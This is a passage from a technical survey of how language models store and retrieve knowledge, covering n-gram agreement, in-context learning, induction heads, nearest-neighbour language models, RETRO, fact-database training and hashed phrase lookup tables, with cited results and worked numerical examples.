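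Many researchers now look for meaningful features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the original neurons are nearly as easy to interpret as these learned features. But a neuron can respond to a recognizable pattern without being the only place where the model stores a fact.

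### Matching predictions with rules from the training text

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. The simplest n-gram rule finds every place in the training text where the last few tokens of the context occur and counts which tokens came next. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how often such rules agree with a transformer's top prediction. His rules use up to seven tokens of context and can keep a token, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. For example, if a rule replaces "tired" in "the tired dog" with a wildcard, it also counts passages with "the brown dog".

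Nguyen tested a model with 160 million weights on unseen children's stories from the TinyStories dataset and one with 1.4 billion weights on unseen Wikipedia text.

| Rule | Agreement, TinyStories | Agreement, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Longest match, up to seven tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best-fitting exact match, up to seven tokens | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Best-fitting of all 378 rules | 78.0% | 65.0% |

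Under another measure of fit, the highest figures rise to 79 and 68 percent. Only the longest-match rule makes its own prediction. In the other rows, Nguyen chose a rule for each token after seeing the model's output, so the results describe the model's predictions without explaining how it arrives at them. He acknowledges this and points out that a large enough set of arbitrary rules could always match the model's top choice.

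He therefore also compared the full probability distributions, using half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. The average distance to the best of the 378 rules was 0.27 for TinyStories and 0.39 for Wikipedia, compared with 0.47 and 0.60 for the longest match. Even the best rule left a substantial part of the model's behavior unmatched. During training, the models first moved closer to rules with short contexts and later away from them, but kept moving closer to rules with six or seven tokens of context.

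In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed the limit on length and searched 360 billion tokens for the longest match. Their rule correctly predicted 47 percent of the tokens in unseen human-written text, versus 29 percent for a rule limited to five-token sequences. These figures measure agreement with human text, not with a model. Where the language model Llama-2 gave the actual next token a very low probability, the longest match was still right more than 20 percent of the time.

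Mixing the two predictions, as nearest-neighbor language models also do, lowered the perplexity of the largest Llama-2 from 4.65 to 4.20, so the model had not learned everything that a search of training text can provide. But the mixture sometimes made odd mistakes when generating text, because the rule can predict completely irrelevant tokens.

Transformers can in principle represent any n-gram table, but *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that simple counting learns tables with arbitrary probabilities better than transformers do. An arbitrary table has no shared structure for learned features to use, which may be one reason to build hashed n-gram tables into a model.

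### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. One account treats this as kernel regression. If the keys represent the example inputs and the values their labels, an attention head predicts a weighted average of the labels. Ramsauer and colleagues describe a layer that works this way.

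Another account treats it as gradient descent. Take a linear model f(x) = wx that starts at w = 0. One gradient step on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, gives w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction at x = 3 is 3. Attention without the softmax gives the same answer if the keys are 1 and 2 and the values are 0.2 and 0.4:

0.2 × (1 × 3) + 0.4 × (2 × 3) = 3.

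This uses Irie and colleagues' formula in the opposite direction. The "training examples" are now in the prompt, and the head computes the effect of a training step that never takes place. Further layers could carry out more steps and bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, 6.

These constructions show what attention can do, but not what training on ordinary text produces. They require each example's input and label to be available together, but in text the label follows in separate tokens, so an earlier layer has to combine them. Both constructions also sum over the examples, ignoring their order, whereas reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer. Without examples, neither construction has anything to average or learn from, yet language models can often follow an instruction such as "translate this into French" when given none. Examples in natural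 language may therefore serve partly to indicate which already learned task to perform. Some heads may still do something like kernel regression.

### What a single lookup cannot compute

A head in one layer can use the results of a lookup in an earlier layer. This makes new kinds of computation possible, such as finding the earlier occurrence of the last token and repeating whatever followed it.

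| Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|
| A B C D A | B |
| C D A B A | B |
| C B A D A | D |
| A D C B A | D |

A single attention head applied directly to these tokens can't answer all four prompts correctly, even with positional information. Each position contributes an amount for or against B that depends only on the token there, its position and the final A. The sign of the sum determines the answer, and dividing by the total weight doesn't change it. At every position, the two prompts that require B contain the same pair of tokens as the two that require D, so the sums for the first two prompts add up to the same total as the sums for the other two. Correct answers would require the first total to be positive and the second to be negative.

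Two layers solve the problem. A head in the first layer adds the identity of the previous token to each token's vector. In the first prompt, the vector for B then also contains the information "preceded by A". A head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses the final A as its query, finds the token preceded by A, and copies B. In experiments in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, a transformer that encoded absolute positions became less accurate as sequences grew longer, while one that encoded relative positions remained stable.

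Geva and colleagues also found signs of step-by-step computation in their trained language model. About a third of its final predictions were already the top choice in the bottom few layers, and most of the rest emerged from layer 10 onward. When a feed-forward layer changed the top choice, the new one was usually a compromise between the earlier choice and the layer's own, and rarely the layer's own top choice.

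The induction mechanism can copy a pair of tokens that never occurred together in the training text, because it depends only on whether two tokens are the same. It handles "A B … A" and "X Y … X" the same way, although they share no tokens. This makes it an abstraction, even though each of its two steps is a lookup by similarity.

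## Language models that consult their nearest training contexts

A language model normally stores what it learns from training text in its weights. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added an explicit memory, a datastore that holds every training context together with the token that followed it. Their nearest-neighbor language model, or kNN-LM, predicts partly by finding the stored contexts most like the current one and checking which tokens followed them. Researchers can enlarge, replace or remove this memory without changing the network, so they can measure how much the stored examples contribute.

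### From distances to probabilities

The method works with any trained language model and requires no further training:

1. Run the model over a collection of text. At every position, store the vector that the model computes for the context and the token that comes next.
2. For a new context, compute its vector and find the k closest stored vectors. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024.
3. Give each of these neighbors the weight exp(−d), where d is the squared distance between its vector and the new one, and divide the weights by their sum. A token's neighbor probability is the total weight of the neighbors that it followed.
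4. Mix the result with the model's own prediction:

p(token) = λ·p_neighbors(token) + (1 − λ)·p_model(token).

Suppose the context is "The author of *Great Expectations* was" and the search returns three neighbors at squared distances of 0, 1 and 2. Their stored next tokens are "Dickens", "Dickens" and "Hardy". The weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so the neighbor probability of "Dickens" is 1.37/1.50, or 0.91. If the model alone gives "Dickens" a probability of 0.2 and λ is 0.25, which worked best on the main benchmark, the mixture gives it

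0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.2 ≈ 0.38.

A token that follows none of the neighbors has a neighbor probability of zero, so mixing cuts its probability by a quarter. This adds 0.29 to the loss, −log p, which is the most that mixing can add for any token. The rise from 0.2 to 0.38 lowers the loss by 0.64, and the reduction can be much larger when the model's own probability is tiny. Mixing can therefore lower the average loss even if it makes most predictions slightly worse.

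The neighbor probabilities, like the ideal denoiser's prediction, are a Gaussian-kernel weighted average of stored answers. But the ideal denoiser compares raw pixels, while the kNN-LM compares vectors from a trained network, so training determines which contexts are treated as similar. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have nearly the same continuations, and that a reader can recognize this without knowing any of Dickens's titles. They argue that language models, too, are better at recognizing similar contexts than at predicting what comes next.

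Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of a passage about a touring New Zealand rugby team that ends with the words "a significant impact on the". Several stored passages end in almost the same way, but one that describes the same team and continues with "development" received 99.8 percent of the weight. The model alone gave "development" a probability of 0.124, which mixing with λ = 0.25 raises to 0.34. An n-gram rule that used only the last three words would have treated all these passages alike. When they mixed in an n-gram model instead of the datastore, perplexity on validation text fell by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the datastore.

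The results also depended on which vectors were stored. Without a datastore, the validation perplexity was 17.96. It fell to 16.06 when the stored vectors came from just before the last feed-forward layer, but only to 17.07 when they came from the model's final output. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the last feed-forward layer mainly predicts the next token, while the attention layer before it does more to represent the context.

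### Storing text compared with training on it

The main benchmark was WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with 103 million training tokens. A transformer with 247 million weights had a test perplexity of 18.65. Adding a datastore built from the same training articles lowered this to 16.12, equivalent to making every correct token 16 percent more probable. On a collection of books, perplexity fell from 11.89 to 10.89. The datastores contained no new text, so ordinary training had left some useful information in the data unused.

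Khandelwal and colleagues then asked whether storing text could replace training on it. They trained two networks with the same architecture, one on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on about 3 billion.

| Training text | Datastore | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | None | 19.59 |
| 3 billion tokens | None | 15.17 |
| 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 13.73 |

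The network trained on a thirtieth of the text outperformed the one trained on all 3 billion tokens once it could search the rest. A datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough for this. But the full datastore takes about 180 gigabytes, even with each vector compressed to 64 bytes, while the network's weights take about one gigabyte. A larger network might have made better use of the 3 billion tokens.

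In a more recent comparison, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Memory Decoder*) gave GPT-2 models the WikiText-103 articles either as a datastore or as additional training text, and training worked better. GPT-2's original training data excluded Wikipedia, so the articles were new to the models.

| Model | Unchanged | With datastore | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 24.89 | 15.62 | 14.76 |
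| GPT-2 medium | 18.29 | 12.95 | 12.78 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.80 | 12.21 | 11.10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 14.39 | 11.30 | 10.16 |

Further training gave lower perplexity than the datastore at every size. But it also lowered the average score on nine language tasks from 67.45 to 60.84, while the datastore left it almost unchanged at 67.24. Training may have given lower perplexity because these models had only about 100 million new tokens to learn, far fewer than the 3 billion in the earlier experiment.

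A datastore also cannot fully make up for features that do not suit the text. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. Searching a datastore of books lowered this to 20.47, using the best λ for the new domain, 0.65, but a model trained on books reached 11.89 without a datastore.

### A network trained to memorize

Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether a network that memorizes the training examples in its weights could help as much as a datastore of those examples. They trained a second transformer on WikiText-103 without dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. This transformer eventually predicted every training token perfectly, but its validation perplexity was 28.59, much worse than the ordinary model's 17.96. Mixing the two networks' predictions improved the ordinary model's perplexity by just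 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the datastore.

The same training text was therefore available in both the model's parameters and the datastore, but only the datastore helped much. Khandelwal and colleagues conjectured that a transformer has enough capacity to memorize its training data, but that doing so worsens its representations of new contexts. The datastore avoids this problem because it stores the examples without changing the representations used to measure similarity.

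Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, looked for simpler explanations of the datastore's advantage. They noticed that a language model's output layer resembles a small datastore, because it compares the context's vector with one learned vector for each vocabulary token and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The datastore does the same with about 5,000 stored vectors per vocabulary token, but it uses a different context vector, taken from before the last feed-forward layer.

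To separate these two differences, Xu and colleagues froze the network and trained a second output matrix, which takes as input the same earlier vector that the datastore uses but has only one entry per vocabulary token. They mixed this matrix's predictions, and those of several alternatives, with the predictions of a base model whose perplexity was 21.75.

| Mixed with the base model | Perplexity |
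|---|---|
| Network trained to memorize | 21.73 |
| Second output matrix | 20.35 |
| Datastore | 19.10 |
| Another ordinary network with a different random start | 18.94 |

Xu and colleagues report that the second matrix recovers 55 percent of the datastore's gain without storing any examples. Much of the benefit therefore comes from combining two representations of the same context. When the second matrix and the datastore both used the final vector, which the ordinary output layer already uses, the matrix did at least as well as the datastore.

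Approximate search explains some of the remaining improvement. Finding the exact nearest neighbors among 150 million entries is slow, so a kNN-LM usually uses approximate search, which finds most of them and estimates their distances. Xu and colleagues expected exact search to do better, but its perplexity was worse, at 19.74 compared with 19.17 for approximate search. They suggest that a little imprecision prevents overfitting, since the datastore holds the same text that the network was trained on.

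They also divided the squared distances by a constant, the temperature, before computing the weights. A temperature of 10 would reduce the neighbor probability of "Dickens" in the earlier example from 0.91 to 0.70. Tuning the temperature lowered perplexity by up to 3.7 percent in some settings and nearly closed the gap between approximate and exact search.

The stored examples are still not redundant. Giving the second matrix up to nine vectors per vocabulary token brought no consistent improvement, whereas results kept improving as the datastore grew to its full size. A datastore also improved mixtures that already contained several networks, so it adds something that another ordinary network does not.

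In the last row of the table, a second network with no explicit memory helped more than the datastore did, so predictions from ordinary weights can be a very good addition to a base model. The memorizing network was a poor addition because it predicted new text so badly. The version that Xu and colleagues trained had a perplexity of 1,703 on its own. Choosing the better of the base model's prediction and the added one for each token would lower the base model's perplexity to 17.76 with the memorizing network and to 14.08 with the datastore. The memorizing network had therefore kept some useful information that a fixed mixing weight could not extract.

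The original result now shows only that fitting every training token does not, by itself, give a network a memory it can use in new contexts. It does not show that weights cannot hold what the datastore adds. Cao and colleagues trained a network with 124 million weights to imitate the neighbor probabilities. Used with GPT-2 small, it reached a perplexity of 13.36, better than the datastore's 15.62. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) develops this approach further.

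### Effects on individual tokens

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so large gains on some tokens can outweigh small losses on most. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, found this in a version of GPT-2 small adapted to WikiText-103. The datastore lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 but made only 42 percent of the correct tokens more probable. Perplexity would fall by the same amount if those tokens each became 70 percent more probable and the other 58 percent each became 10 percent less probable.

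Predicting one token much better doesn't help a model write if small errors on other tokens lead the text astray. Wang and colleagues had the model continue 100-token openings for 150 tokens, with and without the datastore. Three professional editors and teachers compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the model without the datastore 51 percent of the time, but 45 pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Automatic measures didn't clearly favor either version. One that compares the overall distribution of generated and human text improved slightly with the datastore, while GPT-3 assigned lower probability to the text written with it.

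The neighbor probabilities also became less certain as the generated text grew longer, and faster than the model's own predictions did. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the search starts from text that the model has written. That text can drift away from the human writing in the datastore, and then even the nearest neighbors are of little use for predicting the next word. A perplexity test avoids this problem because the context is always real text.

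Khandelwal and colleagues argued that a datastore helps most with rare patterns, such as names and facts, because a network has trouble storing these in its weights. Their only evidence was hand-picked examples. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, tested the claim on GPT-2 XL, using a version of WikiText-103 rearranged to put more rare tokens in the test articles. The datastore lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original test set, but only from 17.30 to 15.68 on the rearranged one.

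They then compared the average probabilities that the neighbors and the model gave to each correct token.

| Correct token | Occurrences in the datastore | Neighbors | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 |

The neighbors' predictions were on average worse than the model's for tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times. The search often failed to find rare facts that the datastore contained. For tokens with fewer than ten occurrences, the correct token was missing from the 1,024 neighbors in more than half of cases. The contexts of rare tokens were more scattered, and contexts with other continuations were often closer to the query. Compression also distorted the stored vectors of rare tokens more than those of common ones.

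Mixing could still make rare tokens easier to predict overall, despite these averages. Suppose the model gives a rare token a probability of 0.01 in one context and 0.8 in another, while the neighbors give it 0.3 both times. The neighbors have the lower average, 0.3 compared with 0.405. But mixing with λ = 0.25 changes the model's probabilities to 0.083 and 0.675, and their product, which determines perplexity, rises about sevenfold. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that averages and perplexity can differ like this. Their results are still strong evidence against the idea that the datastore helps mainly with rare tokens.

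### Larger models and reasoning tasks

The gain from a datastore tends to shrink as the base model improves. Xu and colleagues found that a datastore lowered perplexity by 19 percent for a GPT-2 variant with 82 million weights and by 8 percent for one with 774 million. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested three stronger models on Wikipedia text, using a datastore of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews. Perplexity fell by 8 percent for Llama-2-7B and by about 4 percent for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The same datastore raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 7.90 to 8.75 on mathematics textbooks, which come from a different domain.

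The storage needed also grows with the size of the model, because larger models produce longer vectors. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *MLP Memory* that storing uncompressed vectors for 5 billion tokens from a seven-billion-weight model takes 40 terabytes. In their speed test, a kNN-LM generated text at roughly a seventh of the base model's speed, even after they shortened each vector from 4,096 numbers to 256.

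Geng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether lower perplexity led to better answers. On simpler tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the datastores often helped a little, though sometimes by accident. Searching mathematics textbooks raised Llama-2's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 79.74 to 82.55 percent. In one example they examined, the retrieved passages were unrelated to the review but happened to continue with positive words.

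The datastores mostly did not help on reasoning tasks. Natural Questions and HotpotQA are sets of questions whose answers come from Wikipedia, and some HotpotQA questions require combining two articles. Adding the Wikipedia datastore changed the three models' scores on these tests by between −0.7 and +0.4 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2's score fell from 14.83 to 12.05 percent, but Mistral's barely changed. Geng and colleagues conclude that datastores hurt reasoning, but most of the differences are so small that it is more accurate to say the datastores did not help.

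In the following errors, the kNN-LM retrieved tokens that plausibly continued the wording of the question but did not answer it. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the language model without retrieval correctly answered "Tesco". The kNN-LM answered "Asda" because the closest stored context ended with "Supermarket giant" and continued with "Asda". Another question asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*. No single stored context covered both conditions, so the search found passages about the first series and returned members of its cast. When a question required counting musical instruments, the search returned numbers from unrelated contexts.

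Geng and colleagues tested whether better search would solve the problem by building datastores that contained the test questions and their answers, so the correct answer was always among the neighbors.

| Test | Llama-3-8B alone | With the correct answer among the neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA, multiple-choice science questions | 55.80 | 95.60 |
| Natural Questions | 23.64 | 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 25.14 | 49.85 |

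Scores rose sharply, so poor retrieval explains much of the failure. But the model still scored below 50 on the two tests that required it to write out its answer, even though perplexity on the correct answers had fallen from over 100 to about 9. Geng and colleagues take these results as an upper limit on what kNN-LMs can achieve in reasoning.

The mixing formula suggests a less general explanation. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.05 and a wrong one 0.6, and all the neighbors have the correct token. With λ = 0.2, one of the values that Geng and colleagues considered, the correct token rises to 0.24 and the wrong one falls to 0.48. This greatly improves perplexity, but the model still chooses the wrong token. A larger λ would fix this case, but the same fixed λ also applies when the neighbors are wrong. With an ordinary datastore, the researchers found that the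 best λ for OpenbookQA and HotpotQA was close to zero because the neighbors were so often misleading.

The test with stored answers also measures copying more than reasoning, since the model only had to repeat an answer already in the datastore. The base models date from 2023 and 2024 and had eight billion weights or fewer. Geng and colleagues warn that larger models or datastores might behave differently.

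Retrieved text can be more useful when it is placed in the prompt. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) reports that this method improved the results of Llama 3.1 8B by 10 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by 14 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 19 percent on mathematics problems. A model with 70 billion weights also improved. The comparison with Geng and colleagues is indirect because the datastore was different too. One plausible reason for the difference in results is that a kNN-LM adds its neighbors' answers after the network has finished computing, so the network cannot check them against the question or combine facts from two of them. Text in the prompt passes through every layer, where attention can relate it to the question and to other passages.

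## Moving memory between the weights and an external store

A nearest-neighbor language model searches its datastore only after an ordinary network has finished training, so the network learns the same things it would have learned alone. Other designs give a network access to stored text or entries during training, which may change what its weights need to hold. Researchers can test this by switching off the store in the finished model and checking which abilities it loses.

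### Reading retrieved passages inside the network

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, introduced RETRO, a transformer that reads passages retrieved from a large text collection. It works on chunks of 64 tokens:

1. In advance, a separate language model with frozen weights converts every chunk in the collection into a vector.
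2. When RETRO reaches the end of a chunk, it finds the stored chunks with the closest vectors. It fetches each one together with the 64 tokens that followed it.
3. A small encoder processes these passages. Every third layer of the main network, starting with the sixth, attends to the result while predicting the next chunk.

The attention in step 3 is called cross-attention because the queries come from the current text and the keys and values come from the retrieved passages. A kNN-LM can only raise the probability of tokens that followed its neighbors, whereas RETRO can in principle combine a passage with the rest of the context or ignore it. RETRO also needs far fewer entries because it stores one vector per chunk instead of one per token. For the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Borgeaud and colleagues needed 215 gigabytes, compared with 15 terabytes for a kNN-LM.

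The gain from retrieval stayed roughly constant for models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters and was comparable to making the model ten times larger. With a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, a RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters beat models with 178 billion and 280 billion parameters on most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text. But with the same Wikipedia text as its store, RETRO did only slightly better than a kNN-LM on WikiText-103, with a perplexity of 18.97 compared with 19.54. Without retrieval, the perplexity was 22.96.

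RETRO moved little memory from its weights to the external store. With retrieval switched off, it predicted nearly as well as an ordinary transformer. One likely reason is that its training loss covered every token, including the many that the retrieved passages did not help predict. Borgeaud and colleagues also froze a pretrained transformer and trained only the added retrieval parts, using 3 percent as many sequences as in pretraining. The resulting model performed almost as well as a RETRO model trained from scratch.

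### Copying from the retrieved text

A database of nearly two trillion tokens may contain parts of the test text. When Borgeaud and colleagues retrieved from the full database, their model's perplexity on WikiText-103 fell to 3.92. They attributed this partly to overlapping text that their filter had missed. They argued that copying could not explain all of the benefit, because retrieval still helped on test chunks that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with the retrieved passages. It also helped on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after they had collected the database.

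Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, examined individual tokens instead of whole chunks. They rebuilt RETRO with about 425 million parameters and a dataset of 52 billion tokens. For each test token, they found the longest sequence ending in that token that also occurred in a retrieved passage. If the test text reads "was signed in Vienna" and a passage contains only "signed in Vienna", the overlap for "Vienna" is three tokens.

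Retrieval lowered the average loss by 11 percent, with the largest reduction, 42 percent, on computer code. Nearly all of the improvement came from tokens that overlapped with the retrieved passages. For tokens that did not occur in those passages, retrieval made the loss slightly worse on balance. At an overlap of five tokens, the loss was 6 percent of its value at no overlap. Norlund and colleagues concluded that the gains come almost entirely from copying.

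This goes a little too far. An overlap of one token means only that the correct token is somewhere in the passages, and the model still has to select it from more than a hundred others. A model that used the meaning of a passage about a treaty to pick out the city's name would get the same overlap score as one that copied a phrase. Any method that raises the probability of retrieved words will also gain on tokens where those words are correct and lose on the others. The lack of a net gain on tokens outside the passages is stronger evidence, because if RETRO often made inferences from what it retrieved, some of its improvement should appear there.

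Evidence on the type of search supports the same conclusion. In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) found that the benefit of retrieval correlated more strongly with the number of shared tokens than with the distance between chunk vectors (0.49 versus 0.33). They trained with vector search and then replaced it with BM25, an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

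| Search method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.00 |
| Vectors meant to capture meaning | 10.87 |
| Best 1,000 vector matches, reordered by BM25 | 10.46 |
| BM25 | 8.95 |

Choosing stored text by matching words rather than meaning lowered perplexity by a further 18 percent. The most useful text for lowering perplexity therefore has the same wording, and a similarity measure that treats paraphrases as alike can miss it. The result may not carry over to answering questions, because Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested only the prediction of existing text.

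### Splitting one corpus between training and retrieval

A developer with a fixed amount of text has to decide how much to train on and how much to store. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, studied this choice by training models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same corpus and placed the five best passages in the prompt. They then fitted a formula to the results of nine question-answering and reasoning tests:

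L = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹).

L is the perplexity of the correct answer, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of datastore tokens. P(N, D) is the perplexity without retrieval, which falls as the model or its training data grows. The rest of the formula is the gain from retrieval, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each test. On Natural Questions, δ is 0.604 and ζ is 0.258. A model with a tenth of the parameters but the same number of training tokens per parameter therefore gains about four times as much from the same datastore. Cutting the training tokens per parameter to a tenth multiplies the gain by 1.8.

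The gain grows very slowly with datastore size. With the fitted η of one million, going from 1 billion to 10 billion stored tokens increases the logarithm by only 17 percent. Singh and colleagues found that a datastore with one token per model parameter typically provided 91 percent of the largest gain they observed. The fitted η is the highest value their fitting procedure allowed, so the formula can't be used to determine how small a datastore could be before it stopped helping.

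Smaller models gained more in perplexity on seven of the nine tests, but larger models gained more in accuracy on all six multiple-choice tests for which the researchers could fit the formula. Retrieval in small models often seems to make the correct answer more probable without making it the most probable. For example, if a retrieved passage raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.06 and that of a wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.12, the perplexity of the correct answer falls to a third of its earlier value, but the model still chooses the wrong answer.

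In another comparison, Singh and colleagues filled the datastore with text the model had already seen in training. For models with at least 728 million parameters, this gave 72 to 92 percent of the gain from unseen text. A model may therefore be unable to use the contents of a passage it was trained on when a question calls for them. Khandelwal and colleagues found much the same with kNN-LMs. The extra benefit of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and generally approached zero as training continued.

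To compare storing text with training on it, the researchers calculated how many additional training tokens would give the same improvement as one datastore token. A datastore token helped less than a training token below about five training tokens per parameter, and more above that. On Natural Questions, one datastore token replaced 0.23 training tokens at 1 training token per parameter, 2.7 at 10, and 13.6 at 100.

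The benefit of retrieval itself shrank with more training. On the same test, the improvement per billion datastore tokens fell from 0.54 at a ratio of 10 to 0.32 at a ratio of 100. Retrieval replaces many training tokens at the higher ratio mainly because additional training has so little effect there. The exchange rates are also unstable, ranging from −10 to 1,951 across the tests at a ratio of 100. They count text but leave out computation. For the smallest model, converting the largest datastore it was tested with into vectors took about 12 times as much computation as training, compared with a quarter as much for the largest model.

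Early in training, retrieval is a poor substitute for learning from more text, but later it can replace some further training. On tests that depend less on facts, retrieval adds little, so the choice matters less. Singh and colleagues found that even queries written with knowledge of the answer barely improved results on such tests.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

The models described so far could store in their weights anything that helped prediction. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed the training loss to discourage memorizing specific facts. Their models are also called limited-memory language models because the weights are meant to hold fewer facts.

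Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark facts in 1,000 documents, trained a smaller model on these examples and had it mark the rest of a 3-billion-token Wikipedia corpus. Each fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, August 15, 1769. The database holds 54.6 million of them. In the training text, a database query and its result come just before the original mention of the fact:

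Napoleon was born on [query: Napoleon, birth date; result: August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The loss includes the query, so the model learns when to look something up and what to look up. The loss leaves out the result, so training never rewards the model for guessing the date before the database supplies it. The original date after the brackets still counts toward the loss, but the model can copy it from the result. If the model would give the date a probability of 0.01 without the lookup, the loss is 4.6, and training pushes the weights to store the date. If copying raises the probability to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01, and training barely changes the weights to store it.

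When the finished model writes a query, the program searches the database for the most similar entry. If no entry is similar enough, it returns "unknown". Zhao and colleagues compared these models with ordinary ones trained on the same Wikipedia text, and also tested the database-backed models with the database switched off. FactScore measures the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. T-REx tests whether a model can supply the missing word in a factual sentence.

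| Parameters | FactScore: ordinary | Database on | Database off | T-REx: ordinary | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 10.7 | 20.6 | 14.9 | 41.2 | 54.6 | 32.0 |
| 176 million | 10.1 | 30.6 | 11.3 | 46.3 | 54.1 | 34.9 |
| 355 million | 14.4 | 23.9 | 10.4 | 44.9 | 58.7 | 36.4 |
| 382 million | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |

With the database, the largest of these models came close on FactScore to Llama-2-7B, which scored 34.0 and has about 18 times as many parameters. Without the database, all four did worse than ordinary models on T-REx, so their weights held fewer usable facts. RETRO, by contrast, stayed close to an ordinary model when its store was off. The FactScore results are less clear, since two of the four models still beat their ordinary counterparts without the database. The models also kept about 60 percent of their T-REx scores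 without it. Some of their correct answers may be facts that remained in the weights, and others may be good guesses, such as a nationality inferred from a name.

Removing these facts from the loss did not noticeably harm general language ability. The models matched ordinarily trained ones on five tests of language understanding and common sense. These results compare the two training methods and do not measure how well the models would perform with the database removed.

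Zhao and colleagues also tested selective deletion with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They deleted the database entries for 5 percent of the data without changing any weights. A statistical test could no longer distinguish the model from one that had never learned those facts. Its answers to other questions did not get worse, as they did with a leading method that removes facts by further training. The result depends on the database covering all the facts in question. Deleting entries cannot remove a fact that the annotating model failed to mark, since it may have been stored in the weights during training.

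Explanations, procedures and arguments also do not fit in a database that stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, and Zhao and colleagues leave storing them to future work. Even for factual sentences, putting full passages in the prompt sometimes worked better than the database. A 355-million-parameter model given four Wikipedia passages scored 75.8 on T-REx, compared with 58.7 for the database model of the same size, but it did worse than the database model on biographies.

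### Lookup tables for short phrases

Engram, a module from DeepSeek and Peking University, stores something more elementary than facts. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, start from the observation that transformers spend several layers working out what common phrases mean. Earlier research on one model had found that it took about six layers to get from "Wales" to the person named by "Diana, Princess of Wales". A table indexed by the last few tokens could supply some of this information at once:

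1. The program takes the last two and the last three tokens of the text, treating variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token.
2. Hash functions, which turn any sequence into a row number, select rows from several tables. Each row is a list of numbers that training has adjusted.
3. The model joins the selected rows into a vector e and computes a key k and a value v from it, as in attention.
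4. A gate between 0 and 1 compares the key with the hidden state h, the network's current representation of the text. The model adds the value, multiplied by the gate, to h.

The tables need hashing because a vocabulary of about 99,000 merged tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three. Unrelated phrases must sometimes share a row, and using eight hash functions makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows. After normalizing h and k, the model computes the gate as

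gate = 1/(1 + exp(−h·k/√d)),

where d is the length of the vectors. If h·k/√d is 3, the model uses 95 percent of the value, and if it is −3, only 5 percent. The gate can therefore suppress a row that does not suit the context. The search itself uses no learned similarity, since two phrases select the same rows only if their tokens match or their hashes collide.

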